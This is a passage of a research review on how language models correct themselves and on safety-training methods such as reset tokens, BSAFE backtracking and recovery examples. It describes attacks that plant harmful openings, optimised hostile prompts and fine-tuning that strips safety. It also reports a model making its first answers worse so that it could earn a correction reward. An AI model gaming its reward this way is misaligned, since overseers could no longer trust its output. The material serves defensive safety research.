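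The gain depends heavily on how accurate the model was at first. Reconsidering fixed 23.3% of the model's roughly 217,000 wrong answers and spoiled 22.8% of its roughly 103,000 right ones. These rates are almost the same, so reconsidering helped mainly because the model had about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. If both rates held for a model that started at 80% accuracy, reconsidering every answer would lower its accuracy by about 14 points. A better model would probably spoil a smaller share of its right answers, but the risk of such a loss is why a model should not reconsider everything.

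Some of these changes happened by chance, because the model often picks tokens partly at random. But chance alone would produce about as many spoiled answers as fixed ones, so the surplus of fixed answers is probably an effect of the cue. On cryptic crossword clues, almost as many answers were spoiled (5,004) as fixed (5,380).

The gains were larger on the 20% of cases where the model had been least certain. Triggering revision only when the model is uncertain would therefore leave many right answers unchanged, but it would miss confident errors, as a conflict-based speech monitor does. Models trained to discard bad passages also risk resetting needlessly.

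### Correcting words without a change of course

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's main question was whether models that turn back unprompted do better for it. They collected more than a million pieces of reasoning from Qwen and Llama models at different stages of training, on maths, crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. GPT-4o then judged whether each one contained a real change of approach, not just a word like "wait". About 6% did.

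The smallest model got 2.6% of answers right when it changed approach and 16.4% when it didn't. This comparison is misleading because more than four-fifths of the changes came from the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a change. On maths alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the difference shrank to about 8 percentage points.

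They conclude that such changes are symptoms of instability and not a mechanism for self-correction. The evidence shows that these changes seldom fix a wrong answer, but it doesn't show that they do harm. A model that can detect problems at all should make them more often in attempts that have already gone wrong, and those attempts would have had low accuracy without them.

Jia and Mu avoided this difficulty with Gemma 2 9B by inserting the errors themselves, so they knew that every attempt contained one. They changed a number or an operation in school maths problems, and elsewhere inserted claims such as a confident assertion of the wrong answer. Overall, the model corrected the error in 26.9% of continuations and ignored it in 45.3%, but these rates varied widely between tasks.

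| Task | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning problems | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

On the easy maths, the model mostly reached the right answer despite the altered step. On harder problems, its answer depended more on what was written. Changing numbers led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths and in 64.5% on a harder set of multi-step sums. How an experimenter plants the error must matter as well as difficulty, because Silver and colleagues' much larger Llama often failed at school arithmetic after a change to its opening.

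The 27% figure for corrections is probably too high, given how the human annotators labelled such cases, but counting correcting words would not have been reliable either. Jia and Mu first tried a rule that looked for "wait" and "actually". It counted some continuations as corrections because the inserted error itself contained such words, and it missed cases in which the model recovered from the error without mentioning it.

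Some correcting language doesn't correct an error. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) discusses sentences such as "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." They have the form of a repair, but nobody had claimed that it was only a course. This figure is classically called epanorthosis, and the Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian noted that speakers who pretend to reconsider their words seem less calculating to a judge.

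Boggia counted "not X but Y" and similar constructions in texts by three Claude models and by people. In speeches, the models used them 33.5 times per 10,000 words and people 14.9 times. In informal answers to questions, the models used them 1.3 times per 10,000 words and people 8.2 times. The samples were small, the human speeches were mostly from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Boggia suspects that the habit comes from promotional writing in the training text and from preference tuning that rewards emphatic answers, but did not measure either cause.

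McKenzie and colleagues found internal features that contribute to restarts, so Boggia goes too far in arguing that nothing inside a model corresponds to changing its mind when it writes "wait, let me reconsider" in its reasoning. Boggia also points out that the phrase changes the context for every later token. Even a habitual "wait" can therefore make a real correction more likely.

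## Training models to discard a bad passage and start again

When a model writes "wait" and corrects itself, the faulty text stays in the answer and continues to influence later tokens. Since 2023, researchers have also trained models to backtrack. The model outputs a signal that triggers a program to delete some or all of the text, then writes a replacement. The methods differ mainly in how much they delete.

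### Deleting one token

*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) gives a language model a backspace token, which deletes the previous token, to stop errors from accumulating. If each token has a 1% chance of making the text unlike anything the model saw in training, the model has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of writing 100 tokens without this happening. Once it happens, more errors tend to follow.

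The training text for the backspace is ordinary text with random tokens inserted, each followed by a backspace and the correct continuation. When the trained model writes a backspace, the program also rolls back the model's stored activations, so the deleted token no longer affects anything.

Llama 2 7B became more accurate at arithmetic after this training, especially when the inserted errors were wrong digits rather than arbitrary tokens. In four published examples that began with wrong digits, it deleted them every time but did not always reach the right answer. On ordinary prose, a score for similarity to human text rose from 0.85 to 0.91. Adding backspace examples to standard training gave only 0.84, so the gain seems to have come from Cundy and Ermon's new training objective, which makes the model learn from its own output.

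In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) trained small models that can insert, move and delete. The models deleted an accidentally repeated token 85–87% of the time, but deleted a plausible wrong token only 5% of the time, about as often as a correct one (4%). A harmful sentence usually consists of plausible words, so a model that checks only the last token will rarely catch it.

### The reset token

When a model produces the reset token described by Zhang and colleagues (2024), the program removes the whole answer up to that point from what the user receives. The discarded text stays in the model's context during the rewrite, where it may help the model write something safer.

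Their training data contained requests that each had one safe and one unsafe answer. They built an example of resetting in three steps:

1. They cut the unsafe answer at random points and gave each opening to Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.
2. They kept an opening that it classed as unsafe. A random cut might leave no sign of harm, while the full unsafe answer would teach the model to reset late.
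3. They added the reset token and the safe answer.

Let x be the request, u the unsafe opening, R the reset token and y⁺ the safe answer. Training reduces this quantity, averaged over the examples:

loss = −log p(R, y⁺ | x, u) − log p(y⁺ | x)

The first term is small when a model that has just written the unsafe opening is likely to reset and then answer safely. It splits into −log p(R | x, u), which trains the model when to reset, and −log p(y⁺ | x, u, R), which trains it what to write next. The first part adds 6.9 to the loss if the model gives the reset token a probability of 0.001, but only 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. The last term of the loss is ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to answer safely from the start.

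The loss only conditions on the unsafe opening u, as text the model has already written. If the loss also contained −log p(u | x), minimizing it would make the unsafe opening more probable, and the model would learn to begin badly so that it could reset.

Imitating such examples was only a warm-up. Zhang and colleagues next used preference tuning, with two kinds of pair.

| Opening | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
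|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe opening, reset, safe answer | The full unsafe answer |
| Safe | The full safe answer | Safe opening, reset, unsafe answer |

Preference pairs teach the model to reset after an unsafe opening and carry on after a safe one. Preference tuning depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers in a pair. Both answers start with the same opening, so its log-probability cancels out, and training does not directly make the opening more or less likely.

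In the pairs with a safe opening, the rejected answer resets needlessly but also ends in unsafe text, so a model can learn to reject it for the unsafe ending alone. Zhang and colleagues mention a cleaner pair, in which the needless reset leads to another safe answer, but they did not try it.

### Results of reset training

They trained two base models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, on about 1,400 safety pairs and 12,300 general ones, then gave them 1,033 harmful requests.

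| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, same training without resets | 5.2% | 10.8% |
| Unsafe answers, resets taught by imitation only | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Unsafe answers, imitation and preference tuning | 1.5% | 6.1% |
| Answers with a reset, imitation only | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Answers with a reset, imitation and preference tuning | 49.9% | 60.6% |

Llama's unsafe answers fell from about 54 to 15 or 16. (The paper's abstract gives Llama's starting rate as 6.1%, which is Gemma's final rate in the results table.) Llama Guard 2 both selected the training examples and graded the answers, so the models may partly have learned to match what that classifier labels harmful. On a test of general helpfulness, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

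These figures come from runs in which the program always picked the most probable token. With random sampling, the ordinary Llama model gave unsafe answers 14.4% of the time and the reset model 2.8%. With ten tries per request, the ordinary model gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of requests and the reset model to 16%.

After imitation training, Llama responded far better to unsafe text planted by testers than to its own. It reset in 66.7% of cases where testers had written an unsafe opening for it, but in only 0.2% of answers it wrote from the start, even though 4.8% of those were unsafe. After preference tuning, it reset in 98.9% of the planted cases, and only 2.6% of the answers stayed unsafe, compared with 85.0% for the ordinary model.

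Hostile prompts optimised by a program were harder to defend against. Depending on the attack, they still succeeded in 16.5–37% of cases against the reset version of Llama and in 27.5–60% against the reset version of Gemma. Zhang and colleagues conclude that all their models are far from adequately protected.

### Needless resets

The reset model started again in half of its answers, which looks excessive when its ordinary counterpart was unsafe 5.2% of the time. If the reset model's first attempts were about as safe, at most one reset in ten was necessary. Its first attempts may instead have become much worse.

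Another experiment makes needless resets the more likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues lowered the score of the reset token by 20 points, which divides its odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million. The rate of unsafe answers only doubled, to roughly 3%. If most resets had been replacing unsafe answers, blocking them should have pushed the rate towards 50%. The test is not conclusive, because a very confident model could reset despite the lower score. But in two of the published examples, the model declined the request, reset, and then declined again.

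Each needless reset wastes time and computing power. On the harmful requests, users waited an extra second on average for the first word they would keep. About half of the answers contained a reset, so each reset added around two seconds. The system also produced 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Lowering the reset token's score by 5 points removed most of this slowdown and left safety about the same.

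In ordinary use the models almost never reset, so resetting added negligible overhead. The low reset rate matters because harmful answers are rare there, and even a low rate of false alarms would produce far more needless resets than useful ones. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a harmful passage, and a model resets 95% of those answers and 1% of the others. In 100,000 answers, it would make 95 useful resets and 999 needless ones.

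A needless reset can also replace a good answer with a worse one. Most training examples of resetting end in a cautious answer to a harmful request, so a model that resets while explaining the side effects of a medicine might not return to the explanation. A model has to balance resetting quickly against waiting for more evidence that the text is harmful, much as speakers can stop at once or wait until they are ready to continue.

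### Going back to a chosen point

Deleting everything makes sense when the request is harmful, because none of the answer is worth keeping. It makes less sense when a long, useful answer contains one offensive remark. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, therefore trained models to replace only the faulty passage. The model does this as follows:

1. It writes a backtrack token, which can name the rule it has broken, such as a rule against toxic language.
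2. It copies out the faulty passage, which identifies the text to remove.
3. It writes a replace token and a safe substitute.
4. It continues with the rest of the answer.

Giving each rule its own token lets an operator adjust each check separately. A medical researcher, for example, could relax the rule against medical information without changing the others.

For training data, Sel and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B write 128,000 questions with answers that began well, then turned harmful, and included a safe replacement. They mixed in ordinary instructions and maths problems. As with the reset token, they did not train the model to produce the harmful passage when it first appeared, but they did train it to copy the passage after a backtrack token.

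BSAFE was tested on 100 prewritten partial answers, each with a helpful opening followed by the start of a toxic passage. Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52% of cases with ordinary instruction training, 45% with a reset method and 9% with BSAFE. The comparison used the reset method from Qi and colleagues (2024) rather than the preference-tuned version from Zhang and colleagues, which might have done better. The test answers also had the same form as BSAFE's training data.

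The special tokens also helped preserve safety training, which later fine-tuning can erase even when nobody intends it to. Sel and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 100 harmful examples but kept the probabilities of the backtrack tokens close to their original values wherever the original model was likely to use them. On harmful requests with planted openings, the fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers 7.7% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a method that protects only the first few tokens of an answer.

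Training with BSAFE left Gemma 2 9B's maths scores almost unchanged. The model solved 66.6% of school problems, up from 66.4%, and 35.4% of harder ones both before and after. A year later, some of the same researchers reported a larger loss in general conversation, which the maths tests had not measured. A judge model preferred a model trained on BSAFE's data to an ordinary one only 28.2% of the time. The researchers attributed this to the training answers, which were generic and of lower quality.

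### Naming the fault and the distance

Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, shortened the signal to two tokens. One indicates the kind of violation, and the other gives the number of tokens to delete. The program removes that many tokens from the output, and the model continues writing. As with a reset, the deleted text stays in the model's context.

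The two tokens serve some of the same functions as an editing term and the first word of a spoken repair, but they give the program an exact number, so it does not have to infer how much to discard. If the number is wrong, the program leaves part of the faulty passage in place or deletes some good text.

The new training data started from good answers written by the model itself. The researchers inserted a harmful passage where it fitted the context, so they knew exactly how far back the model should go, and the original answer supplied a continuation in the model's own style. Ideally, a model trained on 300,000 such examples would be as good at conversation as before. In the judge's comparison, it had a win rate of 49.4%, against 50.6% for the ordinary model.

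They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. A second model, the critic, checked the answers for violations and scored them.

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without going back | +1.0 |
| Wrote a violation and did not go back | −1.0 |
| Went back from a violation and wrote a safe, coherent and useful replacement | +1.0 |
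| Went back from a violation but replaced it badly | −0.2 |
| Went back from harmless text | −0.5 |

These numbers determine how likely a violation must be before the model should delete anything. Let q be the probability that the latest passage is a violation, and assume that the replacement would be good and the rest of the answer safe. The expected reward is q − 0.5(1 − q) for going back and (1 − q) − q for continuing, so going back is better only if q is above 3/7, or about 43%. That threshold may be reasonable for a rude remark. For instructions that could get someone killed, a developer would presumably accept more false alarms, and could lower the threshold by raising the score of the token for that category when the model is in use.

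Sel and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. The table shows the range of unsafe answers across the five models.

| Training | Harmful requests | Violation planted mid-answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training | 24–28% | 68–81% |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 22–25% | 61–72% |
| Circuit breakers | 17–21% | 13–18% |
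| Backtracking taught by imitation | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Backtracking taught by imitation and reinforcement learning | 1–2% | 3–7% |

Imitation was enough for planted violations, and reinforcement learning did not improve on it. On harmful requests, where the model had written the violation itself, reinforcement learning cut the violation rate from about 15% to 1–2%. This matches the reset results, where Llama, after imitation training, reacted to openings that testers had written but hardly ever to its own.

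Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found a similar gap in maths and Sudoku. They trained small models on solutions with inserted errors, each followed by a statement that the step was wrong and then the correct step. On Sudoku, a Qwen2.5 model detected 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of the errors made by a normally trained copy of the model. On multiplication, it detected 78% of the normally trained copy's errors but corrected only 40%. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the mistake a quarter of the time.

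For multiplication, the inserted errors included over 95% of a sample of the models' real errors, so unrealistic errors are not an obvious explanation. Real errors differ from inserted ones because they happen in contexts that mislead the model, and the same context can mislead it again when it checks. Reinforcement learning gives the model practice in those contexts.

The final models' scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths changed by no more than half a percentage point. Those tests do not measure how often a model deletes harmless text in conversation. The method also depends on the critic. The main critic was about 98% accurate on 100 hand-made cases, but with a weaker one that was 82% accurate, the models still gave unsafe answers to only 2–4% of harmful requests.

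### One bad sentence under three methods

Suppose a model is writing a 600-token explanation of a tax form. The first 400 tokens are sound, the next 20 form a sentence that insults the reader, and the remaining 180 are not yet written. The model detects the insult as soon as it finishes the sentence, and a polite sentence of 20 tokens should replace it.

| Method | Good tokens deleted | What the model writes after the insult | Total tokens written |
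|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 400 | A reset token and a complete answer of 600 | 1,021 |
| BSAFE | 0 | A backtrack token, a copy of the insult (20), a replace token, the polite sentence (20) and the remaining 180 | 642 |
| Backtracking feedback | 0 | A category token, an instruction to delete 20 tokens, the polite sentence (20) and the remaining 180 | 622 |

An answer without the insult would have taken 600 tokens. The correction adds 421 tokens to that with a reset, 42 with BSAFE and 22 with backtracking feedback, or about 8.4, 0.8 and 0.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. A one-token backspace would add 40 tokens, because the model would need 20 backspaces.

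If the sentence had been harmless, a reset would have discarded 420 good tokens, while either of the other methods would have discarded only 20. A developer can therefore tolerate more false alarms when the model deletes less.

The savings were larger in practice than in this example. Sel and colleagues found that backtracking feedback used 72.6 fewer tokens per corrected answer than BSAFE, saving about 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on hosted models. The program can hide the insult from the user with only a small buffer if it deletes a short passage, but to hide a reset it must withhold the whole answer.

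### Whether deletion makes models careless

A model that can delete its mistakes might stop trying to avoid them. The reward table partly supports this worry, because a safe first attempt and a successful correction both earn +1.0. The model has a reason to avoid violations only because corrections sometimes fail. If 90% of its replacements were good, a violation followed by an attempted correction would earn 0.88 on average, so the model would have little incentive to write safely the first time.

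To show that backtracking matters, Sel and colleagues blocked the backtracking tokens in a model trained to use them, then gave it harmful requests. It gave unsafe answers 18% of the time, compared with 1% when it could backtrack. An ordinary model gave unsafe answers 24% of the time, and one trained with reinforcement learning but no backtracking did so 22% of the time. Learning to backtrack had therefore not made the model's first attempts less safe than those of the other models. The test covers one set of requests, however, and a model that is about to backtrack may behave oddly when it can't.

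The experiment with the reset token's score supports the same conclusion. Even when the token was far less likely, the model gave unsafe responses only about 3% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the model that had never learned to reset.

Work on maths provides more controlled evidence. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on computer-generated problems and inserted wrong steps into the solutions, each followed by a token meaning "go back". When each step in the training solutions had a 20% chance of starting with an error, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on hard problems. They made few errors even though the training data was partly meant to show errors being fixed.

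Errors can be common in the training data without any single wrong step being the most likely choice. Suppose two possible next steps are right and eight are wrong, and the data contains an error half of the time. Each right step then has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that favours the most likely step will usually choose correctly. Models trained at this 50% error rate went back two to four times per problem, but accuracy on one hard set still rose from 78% to about 94%.

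Ye and colleagues found that they generally did not need to exclude the wrong steps from the loss, although doing so reduced retries at the highest error rate. Diab's models wrote slightly better text when he excluded the wrong tokens, but the improvement was not much larger than the difference between two identical runs. *Step Back to Leap Forward*, a 2025 method for reasoning problems, also trains the model on the correct part of a solution and on the signal to go back.

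*Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) excludes the wrong step from this training. This exclusion matters more for harmful text, because even a rare unsafe opening can do damage if the deletion fails.

In the same maths experiments, Ye and colleagues tried adding error correction late, by adjusting a small share of the parameters of a model trained only on correct solutions. The model did not learn to correct errors well, although a similarly light adjustment was enough for it to detect them. Correcting a wrong step requires finding a different one, whereas after a reset on a harmful request the model usually only has to decline, which it may already know how to do. This may be why fairly brief fine-tuning worked for Zhang and colleagues.

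Carelessness is a more realistic danger when the reward depends on improvement. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model for correcting a flawed first answer. A model can exploit this by making its first answer worse so that it has something to correct, and the researchers saw this happen during development. First answers did not become less accurate in the runs they reported, but they could tell only because they had scored those answers separately. A developer who looks only at the text left after deletion would not have those scores.

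## Training models to turn back without deleting anything

Backtracking requires a program that can delete text. Developers can instead leave the faulty text in place and train the model to follow it with a refusal or a correction, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it wrote "However". The user then sees both the fault and the repair, just as a listener hears both in speech. Models need this training because ordinary safety training mostly changes how an answer begins.

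### Why safety training acts on the first words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with their base models, which had learned to continue text but not to refuse requests. On 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma 7B base model, the same opening cut the rate of harmful answers from 85.4% to 1.0%.

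A base model can already continue a refusal, so safety training can make it look safe just by making a refusal's first few words likely. Qi and colleagues found signs of this when they compared the probabilities that base and safety-trained models gave to each token of a harmful answer. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

In the extreme case, training would reduce the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leave the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The model would never give the answer unaided, but it would complete it every time if the first token got into the text some other way.

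Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken this kind of safety. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they let fine-tuning change the first five tokens of an answer much less than later tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good.

Qi and colleagues blame the lack of harmful openings in the training data. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers. Once it has learned to refuse from the first word, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what follows one.

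Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how models learn. Once a refusal has begun, its later tokens are easy to predict, and a model learns little from a token it already expects. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for a token with probability p is −log p, and the force with which training pushes up that token's score is

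push = 1 − p

Suppose the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02 and a later word a probability of 0.98. The training push is 0.98 on the first word and 0.02 on the later one, so it is 49 times as strong on the first.

Preference tuning has a similar problem that missing examples cannot explain, because it occurs even when the rejected answers contain complete harmful text. If the model gives a harmful token a probability close to 1, training lowers that probability only weakly. The harmful continuations the model is most likely to produce therefore get the least correction.

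Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this result. They assume that, beyond some position, the base model gives every next token in the training answers a probability above 1 − ε. If the training steps are few enough and small enough, the probabilities at those later positions stay close to the base model's.

Real text is less predictable than that. In two Llama base models, the next token's probability rose sharply after the first few positions on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The researchers don't treat this as literal confirmation of their assumption. They consider a probability of 0.5 high for ordinary prose, where several words would often fit. At 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, so predictability probably explains only part of why the effect of safety training stays near the start.

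### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to add the missing case to the training data. Each of their recovery examples contains a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. They mixed these with ordinary instructions x′ and the answers y′ that the model had given before the new training, to preserve its normal behaviour. Training reduces the average of

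loss = α × [−log p(r | x, h₁…hₖ)] + (1 − α) × [−log p(y′ | x′)]

The weight α was 0.2. Half of the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. As with the reset token, the harmful opening is context and doesn't count toward the loss, so the model does not learn to produce it.

In these examples, the harmful text can stop in the middle of a phrase, and the refusal follows at once, without a "however" or any other editing term. Qi and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to write such text, but breaking off mid-phrase is normal in speech. Haiku finished its harmful sentence before refusing, and a model that learns to break off mid-phrase would not have to.

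The researchers fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 256 harmful requests of this kind. The table shows how often it gave harmful answers before and after.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Hostile prompts optimised by a program | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

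The model did slightly worse on ordinary instructions after this training. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

The last test used no planted text, so the improvement extends to answers the model wrote from the start. The rates don't show whether the model recovered from its own bad openings or produced fewer of them. It may have produced fewer because half of the safety examples were ordinary refusals.

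### Teaching models to correct early

In *Course-Correction*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) used preference tuning, which can also teach a model that an early correction is better than a late one. They first measured how well ten open models could already turn back. They gave each model 500 harmful requests, each followed by the first 10 to 80 tokens of a harmful answer. For each opening, they sampled 20 continuations of up to 32 tokens and had GPT-4o judge which ones changed course.

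The average correction rate ranged from 10.3% for Qwen2 0.5B to 96.3% for Llama 3 8B. Size was a poor predictor, since Qwen2 7B scored 85.5% and Qwen2 72B scored 18.2%. Nine of the ten models had gone through safety training, so that alone is also a poor predictor of whether a model can recover.

Longer harmful openings made recovery harder for some models, but for Llama 2 and Vicuna the recovery rate fell at first and then rose. Xu and colleagues suggest that it may have risen because more text gives the model more evidence that something is wrong. They also suggest, less encouragingly, that some models add a warning only after supplying the harmful content.

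To build their training data, the researchers started with 50,000 harmful requests and complete harmful answers, then did the following:

1. They cut each answer at four punctuation marks, roughly one, two, three and four fifths of the way through.
2. After each cut they added a random corrective phrase, such as "However, I cannot provide", and had Llama 2 7B finish the correction.
3. They ranked six answers to each request. A fully safe answer came first, then the four corrected answers from earliest to latest, then the full harmful answer.
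4. They used every possible pair from each ranking, 15 per request, for a total of 750,000 pairs.

Annotators accepted 98% of a sample of 200 generated corrections.

Five of the 15 pairs contain the fully safe answer, so they mainly train the first words. In the other ten, both answers begin with the same harmful text, and the better one turns back while the other continues. The turn comes at the first cut in four of these pairs, at the second in three, at the third in two and at the last in only one. The design favours early correction but gives the model few examples of turning back late.

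Training raised the average correction rate of Llama 2 7B from 61.6% to 83.5%, and that of Qwen2 7B from 85.5% to 86.9%. Both models also resisted four kinds of hostile prompt better, though one kind still succeeded against Qwen2 97% of the time. Xu and colleagues report that general performance fell by less than 1%. Most of their test results are consistent with that, but Qwen2's conversation score fell from 8.41 to 7.95.

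The corrections are abrupt. In one published example, Llama agrees to help and refuses in the next sentence. In another, Qwen2 breaks off after a comma and writes "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." Levelt's speakers usually marked an error with the same editing term, "sorry."

### How far the training reaches

Recovery training works best on errors similar to those in the training examples. In Any-Depth Alignment, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on recovery examples refused only about 40% of the time after 500 harmful tokens, and refused less often as the harmful text grew longer. Qi and colleagues' training examples contained at most 100 harmful tokens.

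The position of the fault also matters. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in three ways, then tested each version with 50 tokens of harmful text placed at the start of the answer or later in it. The table shows how often the model went on to give a harmful answer.

| Training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text later |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 9.0% | 22.3% |
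| Recovery from harmful text at later positions | 11.0% | 3.4% |

For the last row, the researchers tried 32 positions in each answer and trained the model on the one where it was most likely to continue instead of turning back. This helped greatly with faults later in the answer but made little difference to harmful openings. Both kinds of recovery training still left about 21% of answers harmful when a harmful opening ran to 100 tokens, because the training passages were all 50 tokens long.

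Developers may be able to suppress harmful tokens later in a response without training on recovery examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes preference tuning that presents the training pairs in planned stages. Averaged over three models, this method suppressed harmful tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference tuning. But a repair also requires replacement text, and this measure does not show what the models would write instead.

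### Errors and corrections in arithmetic

Correcting a calculation is harder than declining a request, because the model has to find the right step. Ye and colleagues studied this with their computer-generated school math problems, whose solutions define one quantity after another. Models typically err by starting on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on, such as a school's total number of backpacks before the number in each classroom.

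Even models trained only on correct solutions showed internal signs of such errors. Ye and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether the quantity the model had just named could be calculated yet. The classifier was right 99% of the time across all the quantities in a problem, but when the model had chosen the wrong quantity, it detected the error only about 60% of the time.

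The signal appears after the model has named the quantity, which makes it an outer loop. Ye and colleagues argue that the model considers many quantities before it names one and can attend properly to that one only afterwards. Haiku likewise had to write the word for the subject of a harmful request before it represented what that word meant.

The researchers then had a program go back to the end of the previous sentence whenever the classifier detected an error, so the model could try again, up to ten times per solution. They compared this with using a perfect detector, which had access to the right answer, and with models whose initial training data included errors and corrections. The table gives the results for one set of hard problems.

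| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No retries | 78.2% |
| Retries triggered by the model's internal signal | 79.6% |
| Retries triggered by a perfect detector, up to 10 per solution | 87.8% |
| Retries triggered by a perfect detector, up to 50 per solution | 90.3% |
| Initial training on errors followed by corrections | 94.5% |

Even with perfect error detection and 50 retries, a model did worse than one trained on corrections. A retry samples from nearly the same probabilities that produced the error. The model trained on corrections uses a "go back" token that deletes nothing, so the error stays in its context, and the model has learned what tends to follow such an error.

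The errors in the training data don't need to be realistic. Ye and colleagues also made errors by copying a later step of a correct solution to an earlier point, then adding the "go back" token and the right step. This requires no understanding of the problem, so a program can do it. Training on these errors still raised accuracy from 78% to 91%.

The timing of the training mattered more. Light fine-tuning of a finished model had failed. Full fine-tuning worked, but only with enough data that it resembled additional pretraining. Ye and colleagues suspect that models get little practice at self-correction from ordinary text because writers delete their errors before anyone reads them. Levelt's recordings of speech still contain such errors.

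These problems are artificial, with the arithmetic kept deliberately easy, and the researchers don't claim that the same data would improve a commercial model.

### Recovering from flawed reasoning

Models that reason before they answer have another chance to turn back, but they tend to follow the reasoning already there. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, gave several models the first 200 words of another model's reasoning about harmful requests. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate of safe answers fell from 72.2% to 35.1% when it was given reasoning from the least safe model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's rate rose from 57.8% to 71.2% when it was given the Qwen model's reasoning.

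Peng and colleagues therefore put flawed reasoning into reinforcement learning. They paired harmful requests with reasoning that leaned towards helping, and harmless ones with reasoning that leaned towards refusing. The model continued from there and received a reward based on its final answer. Training updated the model only on the tokens it had written itself. It had no corrections to copy, so it had to find a continuation that led to a good answer.

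They used 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models often refuse, and 3,000 maths problems. About half of the requests came with flawed reasoning, but none of the maths problems did. The table shows results for the 8B Llama model. The first three rows give the share of safe answers, and the last gives a helpfulness score.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With flawed reasoning |
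|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same requests with flawed reasoning planted | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Disguised harmful requests, nothing planted | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model refuse more harmless requests, and the new method avoided this. Training the model to abandon mistaken refusals probably helped. Haiku had no such training, as far as anyone knows, and it continued its mistaken refusal for the rest of the answer.

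The third row matters most for ordinary use, because nobody planted bad reasoning in the model's output. The result may mean that the model started better or that it recovered more often. Peng and colleagues report that their models revised unsafe or mistaken reasoning more often than models with ordinary training, which suggests that recovery played some part. Maths scores did not fall, and answers were about as long as before.

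The details of the planted text made a difference:

- Safety was best when some of the harmful requests came with flawed reasoning and some did not. When all of them did, the model did not learn to start safely by itself.
- Longer flawed passages generally helped up to 500 words, but at 700 both safety and helpfulness declined.
- Planting safe reasoning worked worse than planting nothing. The model could earn the reward by following the planted text, so it never had to correct anything.

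In another test, the researchers replaced the model's entire reasoning with flawed reasoning, so that it had to answer at once. The 8B model still answered safely 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Because it could not correct the reasoning first, its safe answers must have contradicted it. That is the safer outcome here, but anyone reading the reasoning to predict what the model would do would have been misled.

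### Planted errors and the model's own

Researchers often plant errors so that they know where the fault is and what should replace it. But models react to planted errors much more readily than to real ones, as Wu and colleagues found with Sudoku. Ye and colleagues' classifier shows a similar but milder gap, with 99% accuracy overall and about 60% on real errors.

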